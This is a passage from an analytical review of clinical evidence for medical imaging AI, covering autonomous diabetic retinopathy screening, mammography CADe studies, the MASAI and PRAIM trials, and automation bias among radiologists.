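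The case for autonomous screening depends on reaching people who would otherwise go unexamined. The ACCESS trial tested this in 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). It randomly assigned them to either an IDx-DR examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist, with a scripted explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the first group had been examined, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second.

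The result is impressive, but the study design made it nearly certain because the first group had the examination on the spot. Photographs taken in the same clinic and read remotely by a human might have achieved the same completion rate. Wolf and colleagues rejected that comparison on the grounds that a specialist's examination is the standard of care.

Of the 25 people the software flagged, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye specialist, which the paper compares with 22% of the control group. But the first percentage covers only people who had just heard that they had eye disease, while the second covers the whole control group. In absolute numbers, 16 people in the software group and 18 in the control group saw a specialist. The 16 all had a positive result, and none of the 18 turned out to have the disease.

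Even among the 16, many were probably healthy. A retina specialist who reviewed the software's images put its sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. These figures imply that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a trial in Rwanda that better isolates the effect of an immediate result. Researchers screened 827 people with diabetes and randomised the 275 whom the software judged to need referral either to hear at once or to wait for a human grader. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and almost half of those who heard at once still did not attend.

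At these rates, better follow-up attendance could bring more people to treatment than competition over sensitivity. Suppose software screens 100 people with the disease and flags 87 of them, and 64% of those flagged see a specialist. About 56 then reach treatment. Raising sensitivity from 87% to 93% would add four people, while raising attendance from 64% to 80% would add 14. The only special control that addresses attendance is the warning that users must advise patients to seek follow-up.

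Adoption has been slow. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who have a competing product to promote, cite 2024 research finding that autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of diabetic eye screening in the United States. IDx-DR's maker reports installations in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). Both figures can be true if most of those clinics screen few patients with it.

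### A higher bar or a different one

The standard for measuring accuracy seems higher for autonomous devices. IDx tested its software on new patients, had the intended users operate it, and checked its results against better images than the software had. Makers of assistive devices can usually rely on archived images taken by skilled staff, and most of those in Yuba and Iwasaki's survey did. Archived images were also available for retinal software. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of EyeArt on stored images from 101,710 visits to 404 clinics, but the clinical evidence in the device's clearance summary came from 655 people examined prospectively. IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in the clinic, which shows how much testing on archived images can overstate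 a device's accuracy.

A maker of CADe software must show that it improves its users' performance. A maker of retinal software has to show only how accurate its product is, and can choose the threshold it must exceed. If eye specialists would find 95% of cases from the same photographs, software with a sensitivity of 87% could still be authorised, and nobody would have measured the difference. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. This suggests that IDx-DR would have done well in a direct comparison with ophthalmologists, but those studies had different patients and the IDx-DR trial did not include such a comparison.

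More than half of these patients do not get their recommended examinations, so for many of them the realistic alternative to the device is no examination at all. That is a good reason not to require the device to beat a specialist. It is also a good reason to measure attendance and treatment, but the FDA did not require evidence of either. Wolf and colleagues describe the reading centre's grades as a prognostic standard, because they are tied to what later happens to patients' sight. This makes the grades a better reference than one doctor's opinion, but it does not show that anyone kept their sight because of the device.

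An examination by a person also covers more than one disease. In the 2017 trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to, and its label carries a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. A radiologist using a CADe product may still notice something else. Comparing sensitivity and specificity for one disease does not measure what is lost when a device replaces the person's examination.

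The FDA relied on other safeguards to address false negatives. According to its summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed, and patients should still see an eye specialist every year. Repeat screening is a sound safeguard as long as patients return, but the yearly specialist visit is a much weaker one because the device exists for people who skip those visits.

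The standard is therefore higher for measuring the device's errors and lower for showing that it improves on existing care. For retinal screening, the FDA's choice is defensible because the disease progresses slowly, a false alarm leads to one specialist visit, and many patients were not being screened before. Those conditions would not hold for software that reported chest X-rays as normal in a hospital where a radiologist already reads every one. There, a comparison with the radiologist would be essential, and the retinal special controls would not require it.

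## Whether reader-study gains appear in clinical practice

A successful reader study shows that clinicians did better with the device on a fixed set of cases. Patients benefit only if clinicians also do better in practice, where most people they see are healthy. Mammography CADe is the best device for checking whether they do, because American clinics have used it since 1998 and cancer registries record which screened women turned out to have cancer.

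### The evidence behind the first product

In June 1998, the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, which scanned mammogram films and marked suspicious areas. According to the FDA's approval record, radiologists were meant to look at the marks only after finishing their own reading. In its announcement, the FDA (1998) credited the device with helping radiologists detect almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80.

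One of the studies behind the approval was published two years later as *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000). It used the previous mammogram for each of 427 cancers that 13 facilities had found by screening. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of those earlier mammograms had warranted a recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%.

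That measures what the software could mark, and it would translate into cancers found only if radiologists acted on every correct mark. The FDA's figure of 88 may rest on similar arithmetic. The agency estimated in its announcement that radiologists miss 20 cancers for every 80 they find, and that they overlook about half of the 20. If the software marked 77% of those ten and radiologists always agreed with it, detection would rise from 80 to almost 88. Burhenne did measure the recall rate of 14 radiologists in practice, which was 8.3% before they had the software and 7.6% afterwards.

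Other tests were less reassuring about false alarms. The FDA approved MammoReader, a rival product, in January 2002. Its evidence summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, describes ten radiologists who read 300 screening examinations. They recalled 18.1% of the women when they used the software and 15.1% when they did not. The software made an average of 3.3 false marks on each examination without cancer.

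In a 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found after a normal result. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but false alarms also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more women. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the invented mammography example, unaided radiologists would have found about 41.5% of the cancers if they had accepted 23.9% false alarms. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from radiologists being more willing to recall women.

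### How the software spread

In 2001 Congress required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay for CADe, and the payment rose in 2002. Radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, quotes Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center on why clinics used the software, and none of his reasons depends on it finding more cancers. Manufacturers built the software into digital mammography machines, and Medicare paid $16.50 each time a clinic used it. Berry added that the software's marks comforted radiologists, perhaps wrongly, and might help them defend a malpractice suit.

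### Three studies of everyday use

Three large studies then compared mammography with and without CADe in ordinary American clinics. All three used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The researchers counted a mammogram as a miss if it was reported as normal and the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

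Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first two studies. The 2007 study covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare results at those facilities before and after adoption. The study's conclusion that CADe reduced accuracy was controversial (AuntMinnie, *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*).

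*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), a follow-up by Fenton's team, covered 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CADe and used it for an average of 27.5 months.

In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of 495,818 digital mammography examinations read with CADe and 129,807 read without it. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read the examinations, which came from 323,973 women.

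| | Fenton 2007, adopting sites (before → after) | Fenton 2011 | Lehman 2015 (without → with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0%* | Odds ratio 1.06* | 87.3% → 85.3%* |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | Odds ratio 0.87 | 91.4% → 91.6%* |
| Recalls | 10.1% → 13.2% | False positives about 8% → 9% | 9.1% → 8.7%* |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 → 17.6 | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
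| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20* | Odds ratio 1.01* | 4.1 → 4.1* |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant. An odds ratio below 1 means the result was less likely with the software. The 2011 ratios are adjusted for differences between patients.

In the 2007 study, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. As in the study of 19 radiologists, the apparent gain in sensitivity can be explained by a greater willingness to recall patients. On the bell-curve assumption, unaided radiologists who let their specificity fall to 87.2% would have reached a sensitivity of about 84%, the same as with the software.

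All three studies give some evidence that the software was better at drawing attention to ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, than to invasive cancer. DCIS often shows up as specks of calcium, which the software marks readily. Some DCIS never becomes dangerous. In Lehman's study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 examinations with CADe and 0.9 without it, the only statistically significant increase in detection. For invasive cancer, the rates were 2.9 with CADe and 3.0 without it.

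The 2011 study also found no signs of earlier diagnosis. Invasive cancers were no smaller, and no less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes, at facilities that used CADe. Yee reports that detection at the adopting sites fell from 3.6 to 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, but this drop disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors, so the software probably did not cause it.

### Objections to the studies

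Radiologists in the 2007 study may still have been learning to use the software, but Fenton's team got similar results after excluding each site's first three months. Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year and again found no benefit. The 2007 study's size was a more serious weakness. Only 156 women screened with CADe had cancer, whereas Lehman's study included 2,520 cancers among women screened with it.

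Another objection is that the studies tested old technology. The first two used film, which had to be scanned before the software could analyse it. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports the researchers' own concern that scanning might add noise. Lehman's study avoided this problem by using digital images, but its latest mammograms date from 2009, before makers adopted the neural networks they use now. None of the three studies is therefore direct evidence about current products.

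Differences between sites are harder to rule out, because nobody assigned clinics to CADe at random. For example, women at adopting facilities were younger and had less dense breasts than women elsewhere. The 2007 before-and-after comparison removes much of this problem. Lehman and colleagues went further and examined 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CADe and others without. These radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference.

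Lehman's team advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup. Half of the 107 radiologists used CADe for at least 93% of their readings, so there were relatively few cancers to count in unaided readings, and clinics might have used the software more for difficult mammograms. The result does have a plausible mechanism, though. In a reader study described in Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, radiologists working alone found 37.4% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, but 30.1% when they could see that the software had left those areas unmarked.

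Some researchers did find a benefit. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a comparison by Gromet, published in 2008, in which single readers with CADe had higher sensitivity and only slightly more recalls. Fenton suggested to Yee that radiologists in such studies follow the instructions more strictly than those in daily practice. That may be true, but it does not justify inferring clinical benefit from reader studies. If software helps only when radiologists follow a procedure they tend to abandon at work, most patients do not benefit.

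Cancer is rare in screening, which probably explains much of the failure. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic case, in which CADe helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, radiologists would have to look at 2,000 to 4,000 false marks and dismiss nearly all of them. Enriched test sets do not reproduce those conditions.

By 2015 Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CADe. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare payment for it and argued that society should not invest heavily in a new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice.

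### The Swedish trial

Researchers in Sweden have since run a study of that kind on a newer product. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

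In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. These radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers.

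The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with the software would be at most 20% higher than with standard reading.

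The table combines the final results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
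| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | (comparison) |

Radiologists using the software found more cancers without more false alarms, so a lower threshold for recall cannot explain the result, though it can explain the results for the old CADe products. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and held across age groups and breast densities. It held for invasive cancer but not for DCIS, the reverse of the pattern with CADe.

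The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is just inside the 20% margin, so the trial showed that the new arrangement was not much worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

The title of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* is stronger than the data support. The software group had 38 larger interval tumours, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of the generally more aggressive types, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. On a simple test, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 28% and 11% of the time, respectively.

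About two thirds of the gain in sensitivity would remain even if the software had not prevented any interval cancers. Based on the rates in the table, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening in the software group and 264 in the control group, a difference of roughly 75. The software group had about 82 interval cancers and the control group about 93, a difference of 11. If all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the difference in interval cancers should have been much larger.

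Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, but doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the software group. Chance may account for some of these. Others may be similar to cancers in the control group that the next screening will find, in which case the software brought the diagnosis forward by a year or two. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

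The expert panel's position paper favours the more hopeful reading, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging because doctors can treat such cancers well. But a slow-growing cancer that would never threaten a woman's life often looks the same. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help show which reading is right.

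The increase in detection narrowly missed statistical significance in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion* (6.1 versus 5.1 cancers per 1,000, p = 0.052). In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report a 29% increase for the whole trial.

### What the software replaced

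In MASAI, the software replaced the second radiologist for most women, which the label "assistive" obscures. The 44% cut in workload implies that a single radiologist read about 88% of the mammograms in the software group. The programme dropped the second reading of these mammograms based on the software's score. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, unlike in arrangements where software clears normal mammograms by itself.

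The trial therefore compared two ways of dividing the work, and it cannot isolate the effect of the software's help on a radiologist. That would have required a group in which one radiologist read alone or two radiologists both had the software. The improvement could have come from the marks on the images, from concentrating second readings on roughly the riskiest tenth of examinations, or from both.

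Under this arrangement, if the software gives a cancer a low score and the only radiologist overlooks it, no second radiologist can catch it. In the comparison of Transpara versions, which used Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave a low score (below 10) to about 13% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, and to 55% of interval cancers. The MASAI results suggest that such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere.

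A newer version reduced the figure from 13% to 6.5% but made no real difference for interval cancers. A programme that adopts the newer version will send a somewhat different set of women to a second radiologist than the trial did.

Radiologists had already tried replacing the second reader with the old CADe software. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, most of the women had their films read both by one radiologist with CADe and by two radiologists without it. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

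This result is hard to reconcile with the American studies. If two radiologists find more cancers than one, and one with CADe matches two, then CADe must have helped. The English radiologists may have used the software more carefully because they were in a trial, as Fenton's explanation would suggest. They also worked in a programme with far fewer recalls than American clinics. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research on this question in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* and judged the evidence insufficient to answer it.

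American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so few of them have a second reading that the software could replace. They need to know whether one radiologist does better with the software than without it, which MASAI did not test. The trial still provides some evidence that the software would help, because a radiologist who can match or beat two unaided radiologists by using it would probably also beat one. The main doubt is whether the result would carry over to American clinics. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, compared with about 9% in Lehman's study, and an American radiologist might respond to the same scores by recalling more.

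Neither product's early evidence predicted its later performance well. The FDA credited ImageChecker with eight more cancers per 100, but the American studies found no reliable gain. Transpara improved the AUC by only 0.02 in its maker's reader study, yet sensitivity in MASAI was almost seven percentage points higher with fewer human readings. The reader study compared one aided radiologist with one unaided radiologist, so it did not test the software as the Swedish programme used it.

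### The German programme and other studies

A much larger German study, PRAIM, kept both radiologists for each examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered more than 460,000 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used software from Vara. The software labelled some examinations as normal, and its safety net alerted radiologists when they were about to pass an examination that it had classified as highly suspicious.

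Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With the software, they recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), and 17.9% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 14.9% without it.

PRAIM comes closer than MASAI to testing assistance in the ordinary sense, since the software was added to the usual two readings. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and if they tended to use it for women who were more likely to have cancer, it would look better than it was. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination and for the software's own prediction, but they could not adjust for everything a radiologist might notice before making that choice. Several of the researchers worked for Vara. The study also had no data yet on interval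 cancers, so it does not show how many cancers radiologists missed.

However, MASAI also found an increase, and its randomisation rules out this kind of bias. The European position paper cites another non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. Because three studies agree, the extra cancers are unlikely to be due to chance. None of the three studies shows how many of those cancers would have gone on to cause harm.

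The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried a third arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score passed a set threshold, the examination went to a meeting where radiologists made a joint decision, even if neither of the first two readers had found anything suspicious. This arrangement preserves two independent human opinions, but it saves no reading time.

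Studies of archived images can suggest which arrangements are worth trying, but results on a test set may not predict performance in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which software working alone had a higher AUC than radiologists in reader studies (0.87 against 0.81), but performed only about as well as radiologists when compared with their original decisions in screening programmes.

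*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on tests of Google's mammography software in Britain. On 115,973 archived mammograms, the software found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over 39 months of follow-up, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. In a simulation, using it in place of the second radiologist raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran it at 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. Its scores on the new mammograms differed enough from those on the archived ones that they had to reset the threshold for a positive result.

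## Whether clinicians catch the software's errors

Regulators ask for less evidence about assistive devices partly because a clinician is supposed to catch the software's mistakes before they affect the patient. The studies of everyday mammography measured how well clinicians and software did together, so they provide little evidence of what clinicians did when the software was wrong.

A clinician's review makes the software's errors harmless only if the clinician has enough information to judge the output, makes mistakes on different cases from the software, gives the output the right weight, has time to check it, and stays skilled after years of working with the software. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and software catch each other's errors.

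### What review is worth in numbers

These conditions can greatly affect how many cancers are missed. Suppose that software misses 10% of cancers and a clinician working alone misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the clinician also misses 20% of the cancers that the software misses. If either can flag a cancer, only the 2% that both miss (10% × 20%) go undetected.

Now suppose that the clinician misses 70% of the cancers the software misses, either because those cancers are hard for anyone to detect or because the clinician looks less carefully when the software has marked nothing. Also assume that the clinician, who makes the final decision, dismisses 5% of the software's correct alarms.

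| Per 1,000 cancers | Independent errors, either can raise the alarm | Shared errors, clinician has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 100 | 100 |
| Clinician misses these too | 20 | 70 |
| Clinician dismisses a correct alarm | 0 | 45 |
| Total missed | 20 (2%) | 115 (11.5%) |

The second result is worse than the software alone, which misses 10%, but much better than the clinician alone. A reader study comparing aided with unaided clinicians would show a large benefit, even though the clinician's review added more misses than it removed.

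If the software misses a share *s* of cancers, and the clinician misses a share *m* of those and dismisses a share *d* of the correct alarms, then

share of cancers missed = s × m + (1 − s) × d.

Review reduces missed cancers only if *d* is below s(1 − m) ÷ (1 − s), which is 3.3% in the example. If the software missed 5% of cancers instead of 10%, the limit would fall to 1.6%. As the software improves, clinicians can dismiss fewer of its correct alarms before review increases the number of missed cancers.

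The example leaves out false alarms, which clinicians can also correct. Suppose that 10,000 people are screened, 100 of them have cancer, and the software wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A clinician who dismisses half of those 990 false alarms spares 495 people a recall but misses one or two more cancers. Many screening programmes would accept that, but the review would then reduce false alarms without protecting against missed disease.

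### What the clinician can see

Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of abnormalities. Depending on the condition, the radiologists also received the software's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the doctor's reasons for the referral, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the software used. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

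Giving radiologists the patient's history brought their estimates 4% closer to the reference standard. Among patients to whom the software gave similar probabilities of an abnormality, radiologists working alone gave higher probabilities to those who had it. The software's AUC was 0.85, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would reach 0.88.

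Clinicians can see many of the abnormalities that the software misses. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that a commercial product from Lunit had missed. Without the software, the median reader found 71% of those cancers.

Other errors are harder to see, as the FDA argued in April 2026. Most of the chest abnormalities in the radiologists' experiment, for example, have no definitive test to settle a disagreement between the reviewer and the software.

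### Whether both make the same mistakes

The British test set also included 14 mammograms on which the software had raised false alarms. Without seeing its output, the readers had a median specificity of 21% on these, so they would have recalled most of the same healthy women. Taib and colleagues deliberately filled the set with the software's errors, so it does not represent ordinary screening. But 21% is so low for experienced screening readers that the same features probably misled both them and the software.

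Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) give a more direct measure in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either software or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random for each case. The second reader could see the first reader's marks and made the final decision.

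The first reader missed a cancer in 52 of these paired readings. The second reader found it in 20 and missed it in 32, or 62%. If the errors had been independent, the second readers should have missed about 16% of those cancers, which was the average miss rate of the radiologists who read first. The published counts combine the software's misses with the radiologists', so they do not give a separate miss rate for the software. They also do not show whether the second reader missed a cancer because it was hard for everyone to see or because nobody had marked it.

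The software and radiologists often miss different kinds of cancer. In the same study, the cancers that the software missed were mostly small masses, while radiologists more often overlooked subtle asymmetries between the breasts. Sossavi and colleagues cite other research in which software tended to miss very small tumours without calcium deposits, while radiologists tended to miss larger tumours with them. The software missed only eight cancers in their own study, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that a careful human reader could catch some of the cancers the software misses.

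### Whether clinicians give the output the right weight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known radiology experiment on it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

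| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when suggestion was right | Rated correctly when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not aided and unaided readings. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, that difficulty would explain some of the gap. Radiologists also had to choose the exact category, and being off by one category does not always change the patient's care. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the experiment measured how radiologists responded to supposed AI advice and did not test a real product. Even so, the drop from 82% to 45% among the most experienced radiologists is hard to explain unless they deferred somewhat to the suggestions.

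In the British study, ten readers first read the mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the software. On the 14 cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The resulting miss rate of 61% is close to the 70% in the invented example. On the software's false alarms, their specificity improved from 21% to 39%. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three areas of a healthy woman's mammogram with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked an area for recall fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them, as the absence of a mark did when there was a cancer. Because all ten did the unaided session first, a general change in their willingness to recall women between sessions could also have contributed.

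Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable less often, in 7 of 30 ratings instead of 19 of 30. The figure for very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30.

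Clinicians can also trust software too little. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the software had correctly marked as first reader, and none that a human first reader had marked. If the software made about half of the 316 correct first readings, as the random assignment implies, second readers rejected roughly 8% of its correct alarms. They were also about twice as likely to correct the software's errors as a human first reader's, mainly by dismissing its false alarms. The scepticism that led them to dismiss false alarms probably also led them to dismiss some of the cancers.

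Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes at once. With the software's predictions in view, their estimates moved 18% closer to the software's but no closer, on average, to the reference standard. The predictions helped when the software was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

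log odds with software = b × (weight of the software's evidence) + d × (log odds without software).

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the software's output is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. For a radiologist who combined this evidence perfectly with their own reading, *b* (the weight on the software's evidence) and *d* (the weight on their own reading) would both equal 1, and the radiologist would count only what the software added to that reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the software too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they also treated its evidence as independent of their own.

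Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that the radiologist and the software each put one patient's probability at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The software's estimate adds no information, so the correct probability is still 30%. A radiologist who treated the two estimates as independent evidence and gave both full weight would arrive at 62%. With the weights estimated in the study, the radiologist would arrive at about 40%, which is still too high, so seeing the software's estimate can lead to a worse decision even when the radiologist gives it little weight.

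*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so its findings are not independent confirmation. It measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. Assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the software was within 20 points of the reference, but increased it by 16.8 points in the rare cases when the software was more than 80 points off. For individual radiologists, the average effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

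Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI and accuracy without the software did not predict which radiologists would benefit from it. They also showed that weak readers can wrongly appear to gain most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will usually do better on the same cases the next time, with or without help. When they measured performance and benefit on different cases, the apparent link disappeared. Their results are compatible with the experiments in which experience protected readers, because those experiments measured responses to wrong suggestions, while Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of all suggestions.

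### Software alone against clinicians with software

In a large study of prostate MRI, clinicians using AI software did worse than the software alone. They would have done better than it if they had corrected its errors and kept its correct answers. The study, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), recruited 61 readers from 17 countries. The test set contained scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Each reader assessed 60 of the scans both with and without the software, at least four weeks apart.

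| | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Readers without software | 0.882 (0.854–0.910) |
| Readers with software | 0.916 (0.893–0.938) |
| Software alone | 0.947 (0.927–0.968) |

The software raised readers' sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. But this closed only about half of the gap between their unaided performance and the software's. Less experienced readers improved more than experts (by 0.053 against 0.018 in AUC) and did better with the software than experts did without it.

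The software had an advantage in this test because its developers had trained it on scans from the same research project, and three of the four hospitals in the test had also supplied the scans used to calibrate its scores. Twilt and colleagues did not test it on a new population, where it might make more errors for readers to correct. Some men with negative scans never had a biopsy, although they had at least three years of follow-up.

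Results were similar for chest X-rays and mammograms. The software that Agarwal and colleagues used, an algorithm published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and most of them would have come closer to the reference standard by copying it. In the mammogram study by Sossavi and colleagues, human review raised sensitivity from 83.6% to 85.2% and specificity from 71.5% to 79.5%. The second readers removed many false alarms but barely reduced the number of missed cancers, because they dismissed 13 cancers that the software had flagged, nearly as many as they added. When a radiologist read first, the final sensitivity was 90.7%.

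In *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) reviewed research on fractures and found that software alone was not consistently better than experienced radiologists. Its sensitivity was lower than theirs for neck and spine injuries, so a clinician who simply accepted its negative results would miss more of them than one who ignored the software.

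### Time and attention

Hospitals often buy software to save time, but checking its output takes time. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 11 studies of lung cancer screening, found that readers were faster with the software than without it. But the chest radiologists in Agarwal's experiment were about 4% slower when they saw the predictions. In the British mammography study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks.

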